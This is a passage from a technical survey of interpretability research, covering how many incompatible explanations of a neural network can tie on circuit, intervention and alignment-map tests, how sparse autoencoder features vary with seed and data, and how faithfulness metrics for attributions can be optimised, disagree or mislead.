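Lee and colleagues give an example from translation. Suppose a neuron causes a network to choose the masculine article *el* in Spanish, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased association between profession and gender, or to men, which would not. Both descriptions predict its activity perfectly on the training sentences. They will also do equally well on held-out sentences from the same source, because those sentences also contain only male doctors. A sentence about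 a female doctor or a male nurse would distinguish the two descriptions.

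## Different explanations that reach the same top score

In Lee and colleagues' translation example, "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" describe the same neuron equally well, so we can't choose between them by score. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could have come from only one value of it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't identify them, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6.

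In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable under a criterion if no incompatible explanation also satisfies it. They define two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behavior in the same kind of terms but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. When incompatible explanations tie for the best score, even a perfect search can't use the score to choose between them.

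### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. The main task was exclusive or (XOR), where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks for this task had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that connect its inputs to its output. A circuit has zero error if it still gives the full network's outputs when the rest of the network is removed. One network contained 85 circuits with zero error.

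Each interpretation of a circuit assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. An interpretation is valid if some cut-off divides each neuron's activations into zeros and ones that follow its assigned gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

In another XOR network, one neuron can be read as either of two logic gates. Its activation was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one was 1, and lowest when both were 1, so it is a "not both" gate with a cut-off of −0.003 and a "neither" gate with a cut-off of 0.321. A second neuron in the same layer can also be read both ways. One valid interpretation treats the first neuron as "not both" and the second as "neither", another swaps them, and both give the same formula for XOR. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from treating a graded activation as a yes-or-no gate.

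As hidden layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are too low because the larger experiments skipped the densest circuits.

### Interchange interventions and alignment maps

A zero-error circuit only has to reproduce outputs. A stricter approach starts from a proposed algorithm and tests whether the network responds to internal changes as the algorithm would. Take two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Run the algorithm on $b$, but give one of its internal variables, $v$, the value it has on $s$. Then run the network on $b$, but give the activations $V$ that supposedly hold this variable the values they have on $s$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the two outputs agree:

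$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=A_{v\leftarrow v(s)}(b)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm and $n$ is the number of possible inputs. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network computes XOR of two inputs $p$ and $q$ with two neurons, $h_1=p+q$ and $h_2=p-q$. It outputs 0 if $h_2$ is 0, and 1 if $h_2$ is 1 or −1. The proposed algorithm stores $p$ and then compares it with $q$. No single neuron holds $p$, and if we swap either neuron by itself, the network's output agrees with the algorithm's on only 8 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.5. But $(h_1+h_2)/2$ equals $p$, and $(h_1-h_2)/2$ equals $q$. If we convert the activations into these two variables, swap the one that equals $p$, and convert back, the outputs agree on all 16 pairs.

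For example, let the base be $p=0,q=0$ and the source $p=1,q=0$. The swap changes the new variables from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Converting back gives $h_1=1$ and $h_2=1$, so the network outputs 1, as the algorithm does.

The conversion is an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations as new variables. For larger networks, researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search, which trains it to make the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. This training effectively optimizes IIA, because the loss measures the error in that match and IIA measures its accuracy.

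A different algorithm also has an IIA of 1 on the two-neuron network. It first compares $p$ with $q$, then copies the result to the output. Swapping only $h_2$ matches this algorithm's output on every pair, without any conversion.

Méloux and colleagues found the same kind of tie in trained networks. In the network with 85 circuits, they tested two XOR algorithms and found 159 distinct mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. The test does reject some candidates, since only 4 of 56 formulas had a valid mapping in the network with the graded neuron. But fewer than 2 per cent of the networks they trained had exactly one valid mapping. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

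Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Networks that perform more tasks may therefore have fewer alternative explanations. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show why.

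### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The alignment map in the two-neuron example only adds, subtracts and halves. Causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA, sets no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
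- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes the network produce it without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Language models are usually transformers. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1. The third assumption can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that it usually holds for language models.

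The proof constructs the alignment map layer by layer:

1. Countably many inputs produce only countably many activations, while there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each activation new coordinates such that any single coordinate is enough to tell it from all the others. Every coordinate then carries all the information needed to work out any of the algorithm's variables.
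2. A swap combines coordinates from the source with coordinates from the base. If the combination never occurs without a swap, the map is still free to convert it back into any unused activation.
3. The combined coordinates determine what the algorithm would output after the swap. The map converts them into an activation for which the network gives that output. The third assumption guarantees that there are uncountably many such activations, so no two combinations need to share one.

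The map is, in effect, a lookup table that contains the right answer for every swap. A perfect IIA then results from how the map was built and is not evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

### Near-perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists, but training might never find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps using reversible neural networks. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to detect when the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer. That would normally suggest that later layers no longer hold the algorithms' variables in an accessible form, but with non-linear maps the drop disappeared. The most complex maps exceeded 80 per cent IIA even on networks with random weights.

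The one exception was the algorithm that stores the whole first vector, whose IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99 per cent on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55 per cent. They conclude that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function the theorem requires.

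A second task used Pythia, a family of open language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and picks the other. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of all four sizes. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. The random networks do not solve the task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee these high scores.

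### Overfitting that generalizes

Sutter and colleagues remark that their proof can be seen as a form of overfitting, since the map has to fit every possible swap individually. But the trained maps scored well on held-out test data, which memorization alone can't explain.

A further experiment partly explains this. No sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same names did. When Sutter and colleagues tested with new names, the map for the random 410-million-parameter network failed. For the trained network, the non-linear map still had a perfect IIA and the linear map a fairly high one. The map for the random network had apparently learned something about particular names that carried over to new sentences containing them. Held-out sentences with the same names could not reveal this, so the new names provided an independent check on whether the alignment went beyond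 the names used in training.

Passing that check still doesn't show which algorithm a trained network uses. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to compute "($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$)" with a chosen algorithm, where each letter stands for whether two vectors are equal. One network learned to hold "$P$ and $Q$" and "$Q$ and $R$" as intermediate results. A rival algorithm uses the logically equivalent form "$Q$ and ($P$ or $R$)". In the layer where training had installed the first algorithm, linear maps gave it a perfect IIA and gave the rival about 0.75. For a network trained on the rival, the pattern reversed, and the algorithm it had not learned scored about 0.65. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks.

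### Dictionaries that change with the seed

A simpler form of the same question is whether two training runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) find the same features. The training loss has many local optima, and the random seed, which sets the starting weights, affects where training ends up. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and matched the features of the SAEs one to one. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

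Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary still had no match in any of the others. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty shared more features than those that keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

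Unmatched features tended to have lower-scoring descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. Its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A feature can therefore look meaningful and still depend on the seed.

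Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and found that a feature had on average a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. They compared only decoder directions, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing features that almost never reappeared had little effect on explained variance, even when the researchers removed four times as many of these as stable features to compensate for their being active less often.

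Although the individual unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. Two SAEs can divide one region into different directions, just as two different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these had nearly the usual explained variance. Some dictionaries are therefore much more reproducible than others with almost the same explained variance, so the metric does not favor them.

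The amount of training data affects reproducibility too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens, and so was accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature. Scores for other uses, such as suppressing a model's knowledge of a subject, went up and down with no steady trend. Feature matching told a different story. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, the percentages of features that matched the reference were:

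| Training tokens | TopK-type SAE: same counterpart | TopK-type SAE: similarity at least 0.7 | ReLU SAE: same counterpart | ReLU SAE: similarity at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 | 85.3 | 47.3 |

"Same counterpart" means only that a feature's encoder and decoder directions are matched to the same feature in the reference, even if the resemblance is weak. One such pair, with middling similarity, matched a feature for medical topics to one for mathematical expressions and code. The stricter columns better indicate whether a feature has been found again. Even in those columns, a shortage of data may not be the only reason features fail to match, because Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared only 30 to 42 per cent of their features when trained on identical data.

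Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data will converge on the same features as the data grow. The proof assumes, among other things, that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. More data can bring an SAE closer to a best solution, but if there are several with different features, more data won't determine which one it approaches.

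### Ways to break or accept the tie

Most researchers who use alignment maps allow only linear ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between a given network and algorithm are not unique, and it also limits how much its linear maps can stretch activations. Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly. The experiment with installed algorithms supports this restriction, since only the simpler maps separated the installed algorithm from its rival. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map may miss variables encoded in such ways.

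Linear maps can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron, added to a language model, that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but isn't connected to anything later. Another direction in the same layer, for grammatical number, controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two into one variable, at 45 degrees to both. Suppose the value along the number direction is −0.5 for a singular subject, and a positive value produces "are". Swapping the combined variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises the number value by half the difference between the neuron's two values, from −0.5 to 0.5. The verb changes to "are", so gender appears to control number.

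The model's ordinary output contradicts this account, because the model also writes "is" after "the woman". A false account that predicts ordinary outputs correctly is harder to catch. The two-neuron XOR network allows a similar account. Its output never depends on $h_1$, yet the swap that appears to show the network storing $p$ needs $h_1$, because $h_2$ is 0 both when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear maps to find such spurious features in trained language models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

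Another option is to allow complex maps but count their complexity against them. A simple map that reaches 95 per cent IIA might then be better evidence than a complicated one that reaches 100. This requires an agreed way to measure complexity and weigh it against accuracy. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it. Their results loosely fit the idea, since linear maps followed the model's progress on the names task more closely than non-linear ones. But they could not give a formal reason to trust the linear maps more, and linear IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

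Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest checking that the parts left out of an explanation have no effect, and recommend a framework from cognitive neuroscience that combines criteria at several levels. Extra tests help only if wrong explanations fail at least one of them. Testing on new names was a useful addition to held-out IIA because the map for the random network failed on them.

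The choice of tests, in turn, depends on what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this to an older debate about when a physical system performs a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, which many philosophers came to see as too permissive because of a series of "triviality arguments". Geiger and colleagues think the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction. On that approach, there is less reason to think an alignment describes the network if it holds only for the names it was trained on than if it also holds for new names.

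Finally, researchers could accept that several explanations share the top score. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations of a network may likewise be acceptable if each helps people predict and control it. In a dispute they cite, defenders of distributed alignment search replied that its explanations still met those goals, even if its interventions activated normally dormant pathways.

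This position assumes that people will use the explanations only where they agree. Explanations that tie on every swap tested so far can still imply different results for other changes. Someone who believed that the two-neuron network stores $p$ would expect setting $h_1$ to zero to change the output, but it never does.

Paulo and Belrose take a similarly practical view of SAEs, calling a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Such a decomposition may be enough for steering a model or finding an unexpected feature, but not for the more ambitious hope, which they quote from earlier work, of listing every feature in a model to verify that it "will never lie". The list would have to be complete, and training with each new seed produces interpretable features that the previous dictionary lacked.

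## Experiments that optimize one metric and measure others

An explanation found by maximizing one metric can be tested on metrics that were not used in the search. Other reasonable metrics should improve too if the search found words that matter to the network. But if it exploited a peculiarity of the target metric, such as the cut-offs at which that metric deletes words, most of the gain should disappear on a metric without that peculiarity.

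*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this second outcome faithfulness gain transfer. Let $f_i$ be the target metric, $f_j$ another metric, $c$ an explanation from before the optimization and $c'$ one from after it:

$$\delta(f_i,f_j)=f_j(c')-f_j(c)$$

A positive value means that optimizing $f_i$ also raised $f_j$. The explanations here are chains of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers, and the optimization trains the model that writes them. A gain may therefore come from a change in the model rather than a better explanation of it. The earlier experiments on word rankings avoid this problem because the search changes the explanation and keeps the network fixed.

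### Searching for the words to keep or remove

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched directly for sets of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. The search could keep up to 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens for sufficiency, and remove up to the same shares for comprehensiveness.

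Their simplest method, random search, draws sets of words at random and keeps the one with the best score. Two other methods use gradients to estimate which words to add or drop. Ordered search uses LIME to give each word a value, then tries sets in order of their total value. The most successful method, parallel local search, starts ten searches from random sets. Each search repeatedly tries a neighboring set it has not yet tested and keeps it only if the score improves. Hase and colleagues gave every method the same budget, typically 1,000 passes through the network, so that none could score better by using more computation.

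Both metrics depend on the network's output for texts with missing words, and the training data contained no such texts. Hase and colleagues give the example of a network trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If "removing" a word means replacing it with a special mask token, every explanation depends on the network's output for that token. Because the token never appeared in the training data, this output reflects the network's starting weights and training settings, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned about sentiment.

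Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

The table gives results for two of the datasets, in percentage points of confidence. SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

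| Dataset and training | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random search | Sufficiency: parallel local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random search | Comprehensiveness: parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, standard | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| SNLI, counterfactual | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ, standard | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
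| BoolQ, counterfactual | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |

A negative sufficiency means that the network is more confident when it sees only the selected words than when it sees the full text.

Parallel local search had the best sufficiency in all ten main comparisons, which covered five datasets and both kinds of training, and the best comprehensiveness in nine. Random search beat LIME, an established method, on sufficiency in nine of the ten. But random search had an advantage that LIME lacked, because it chose the best of many random guesses using the same metric that was then used to evaluate them.

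Most scores became worse after counterfactual training. On BoolQ, for example, random search's comprehensiveness score fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues conclude that the metrics are easier to optimize when the altered texts are unfamiliar, because a search can more easily find a set of words that drives the network's confidence to 0 or 1. Counterfactual training produces a different network, so the drop does not measure how much of any one explanation's score was an artifact. Hase and colleagues still recommend counterfactual training and think it is a mistake to choose the standard network for its better scores.

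*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) later proposes a definition of faithfulness that includes this requirement. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given set of changes to within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs or states changed in that way.

### Does the gain carry over to other metrics?

Hase and colleagues ran a separate search for each metric, so their results show how far a target metric can rise but not whether the gain transfers. Zhou and Shah tested transfer. They used beam search to maximize $\Delta$, the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on a RoBERTa network that classifies movie-review sentences. They then scored the same rankings on four other metrics:

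| Method | Compre-hensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Deleting top word changes label | Share of words deleted before label changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation | Insertion rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
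| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search clearly outperformed the other methods on both parts of the metric it optimized. Even with a beam size of 1, it reached a $\Delta$ of 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per sentence, while LIME took 4.75 seconds to reach 0.649.

Occlusion scores best on two of the other metrics by construction, as Zhou and Shah's solvability theorem implies. Random rankings score best on insertion rank correlation, which measures how steadily confidence rises as words return to an empty text, least important first. Zhou and Shah attribute this result to a flaw in the metric. A good ranking puts words that count against the prediction last, so they return first and reduce confidence before the supporting words raise it, which lowers the score. A random ranking mixes the two kinds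 of words, so confidence tends to rise more evenly.

That leaves three usable metrics. Beam search beat LIME only on the share of words deleted before the label changes, which is the metric most like comprehensiveness, since both delete the top-ranked words one after another. LIME was slightly ahead on whether deleting the top word changes the label, and clearly ahead on deletion rank correlation. Beam search's rankings were still far better than random ones on all three metrics, which might not have been the case if the search had merely exploited the formula for $\Delta$.

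### Noise and human ratings

Zhou and Shah also considered whether beam search exploits quirks of the network. A word might have a large effect in one fragment of a sentence and almost none in other fragments. Beam search could rank that word highly because of the one fragment, whereas LIME and SHAP average over many fragments.

To test for this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to each word's rank. If a high score depended on a few lucky fragments, small changes in the order should destroy it. At the highest noise level shown, with a standard deviation of 4 ranks, two neighboring words swap places about 43 per cent of the time. Beam search's scores on comprehensiveness and on the share of words deleted worsened slightly faster than those of the other methods, but were still the best on both. Zhou and Shah conclude that it overfits to the network only slightly, if at all. The test shows that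 the score does not depend on one exact order, but it cannot show that deleting words is a good way to find out what the network relies on, because it scores the noisy rankings with the same metrics.

Another check compared the importance values with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is. Beam search came second, behind LIME. The search did not use these ratings, but the check assumes that the network relies on the words that people find emotive. Agreement with people may not track faithfulness in general. In tests of three language models, *ICE* (2026) found almost no correlation between how well explanations matched human judgments and how well they scored on a deletion-based measure of faithfulness.

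### Recovering planted words

The most independent of Zhou and Shah's checks used networks that they had trained to rely on known words. They first assigned random labels to the reviews, so that the original text no longer predicted the label. They then planted new evidence in one of three ways:

- a short addition put one word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", at the beginning or end of the review
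- a long addition put a whole sentence there, such as "Not worth the money!"
- a replacement changed common words and punctuation throughout the review, for example turning every article into "a" for one label and "the" for the other.

In the symmetric version, reviews with either label received planted evidence. In the asymmetric version, only reviews with one of the labels did. Precision is the share of planted words that appear at the top of the ranking, counting as many places as there are planted words:

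| Method | Short, symmetric | Short, asymmetric | Long, symmetric | Long, asymmetric | Replacement, symmetric | Replacement, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

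Beam search always found the single planted word, but so did LIME and occlusion. On the harder versions, it did best only when the additions were long and asymmetric, with evidence planted for just one label. Zhou and Shah explain that this version matches how the target metric works because deleting the planted sentence turns the review into a typical example of the other label, so deleting the planted words changes the prediction most. When both labels have planted evidence, deleting one label's evidence does not supply the other's, and beam search loses its advantage.

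A correct explanation can still have low precision. A network that has learned to recognize "Not worth the money!" may need only "money", and a network trained on replacements may need only a few of the altered words. An explanation that correctly left out the unused words would still lose points. But this difficulty affects all the methods, and beam search, despite its large lead on the target metric, was not generally better at finding planted words.

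Zhou and Shah conclude that their findings "largely dispel every concern" about optimizing the metric, and they recommend beam search to practitioners. For this network and these short sentences, the results rule out the most serious concern, that searching for the best score returns nonsense. They give less support to the idea that a higher score means a more faithful explanation, because beam search had a $\Delta$ of 0.720 against LIME's 0.649, but the two were about equally good at finding planted evidence.

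### What agreement and disagreement can show

All six metrics in Zhou and Shah's comparison are based on the assumption that changing an important word should change the prediction a lot. If deletion is a poor way to measure importance in some network, the metrics can all be wrong together. The same problem affects recent work on large language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets. But both metrics it used are based on the assumption that removing important inputs lowers the probability of the original output, so the 40 wins are not independent pieces of evidence.

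Disagreement is also hard to interpret. In November 2026 Shanklin and colleagues published a small example in which three criteria each prefer a different explanation of the same output. A model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Resetting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the example uses infidelity, the average squared error when importance values serve as predictions of how the score will change. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency consider only the two features with the highest values:

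| Importance values | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Someone who optimized infidelity would choose the first explanation, which has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the three. It does badly on those two criteria because they test what happens when two features are kept or removed together. Its good infidelity score does not come from exploiting the metric, since it gives the exact effect of each single feature, even though the result would look like a textbook case of Goodhart's law. The example also does not depend on erratic model behavior, because adding a feature never lowers this model's score.

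An explanation optimized for one metric can fail on another because the search exploited the target metric or because the other metric tests a different claim. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight criteria into three groups, which help distinguish these cases. The first group tests whether importance values match changes in the score, the second whether disturbing the important features changes the score, and the third whether those features are enough to support it. Failing a metric from the target's own group is better evidence of overfitting than failing one from another group.

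Even two versions of one metric may give different results, depending on what replaces the missing input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of replacement value strongly affects how insertion and deletion metrics rank attribution methods for images. *ICE* found a similar effect in language models. Deletion gave higher faithfulness estimates than the alternative it tested on short reviews but, for most models, lower ones on long reviews. With deletion, the explanations did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Most of these failures came from gradient-based explanations that gave the highest importance to function words at the start of a sentence.

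Two studies of image classifiers optimize an erasure metric and then examine properties that such metrics do not measure. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. It also measures how much an explanation changes when noise disturbs the model's layers, since an explanation that stays the same cannot depend much on what the model learned. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimizes the insertion curve and then examines the hidden computation that produces the score, because insertion and deletion metrics do not constrain that computation.

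### Corrected metrics for large language models

The Soft-NS and Soft-NC metrics address the problem of unfamiliar inputs by removing words at random. Each word has an importance score between 0 and 1, which is its probability of being kept in Soft-NS and of being removed in Soft-NC. Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, but higher values are better for both. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can raise its Soft-NS by giving every word a high score, so that more of the text is kept. On long movie reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while the gradient-based method DeepLIFT kept 20 and had a Soft-NS of 0.087.

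Their correction raises all of a method's scores to some power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the comparison for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and summarize the results as the area under a curve. After the correction, no method was consistently best, but random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models tested, Llama and Mistral, each with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

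The results on the corrected Soft-NC were less clear. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average on both models, but on one of them, three other methods had higher averages when BoolQ was excluded. On that model's overall average, random scores also did better than three of the eight real methods. In general, the methods beat random scores only when the share of words was above about one half. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

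Metrics can disagree even more about explanations written in ordinary language. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations that four language models gave for their answers to commonsense questions. On average, the metrics gave opposite verdicts on 48 per cent of the explanations, close to the 50 per cent expected from two fair coin flips. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains models to do well on one such metric and measures the effect on others. It treats the results as evidence about how the metrics are related and does not claim that any of them is valid.

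### Dictionaries trained for reconstruction

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a larger experiment of the same kind, because almost all of them optimize reconstruction and sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on activations from two language models and scored them on eight metrics. One measures reconstruction by how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. The others cover uses that the training loss does not mention:

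- sparse probing tests whether one or a few features are enough to detect a concept
- the absorption metric looks for features with unexplained gaps, such as one for words beginning with S that fails on an arbitrary 5 per cent of them
- RAVEL tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering another, such as the language people speak there
- spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes features for an unwanted cue, such as gender, and measures whether a biased classifier of professions improves
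- targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the features for one class harms only the probe for that class.

The remaining two metrics score automatic descriptions of features and the removal of dangerous biological knowledge from the model.

Gains in reconstruction only partly carried over to the other metrics. The oldest design, the ReLU SAE, had the worst reconstruction, and every newer design also beat it on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Among the newer designs, though, better reconstruction no longer went with better results on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, reconstructed activations less well than the leading designs when few features were active. But in the usual range of sparsity, they had the best results on all five metrics listed above.

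The conflict was clearer with larger dictionaries. As Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and description scores generally improved for every design. Absorption worsened slightly for Matryoshka SAEs and more for the other designs, most of which also did worse on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split general concepts into fragments, which would help reconstruction but make it harder to find a whole concept in a few features. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear on the smaller language model, Pythia 160M, possibly because that model represents the tested concepts poorly.

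Chanin (2026) later questioned some of these measurements. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited six of the benchmark's metrics, partly with artificial activations built from a known dictionary. At the standard setting, TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse.

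These findings weaken the evidence for two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs. Sparse probing tracked the true dictionary reasonably well, and RAVEL's main score varied little between repeated runs, although Chanin could not check RAVEL against a known answer. The audit did not cover absorption. The broader conclusion that reconstruction is an incomplete guide therefore still has support, but the benchmark is less useful for choosing between similar SAEs. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the metrics broadly agreed on the order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For variants of one design, the correlation fell to 0.08. The SAEs had been trained to reduce reconstruction error, and that metric separated them most clearly, which may help explain why researchers keep relying on it.

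### Automatic labels that change with the sample

A more basic problem is that scores for automatic feature descriptions may be inconsistent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) varied four choices researchers make when producing these scores: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples that activate the feature, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description.

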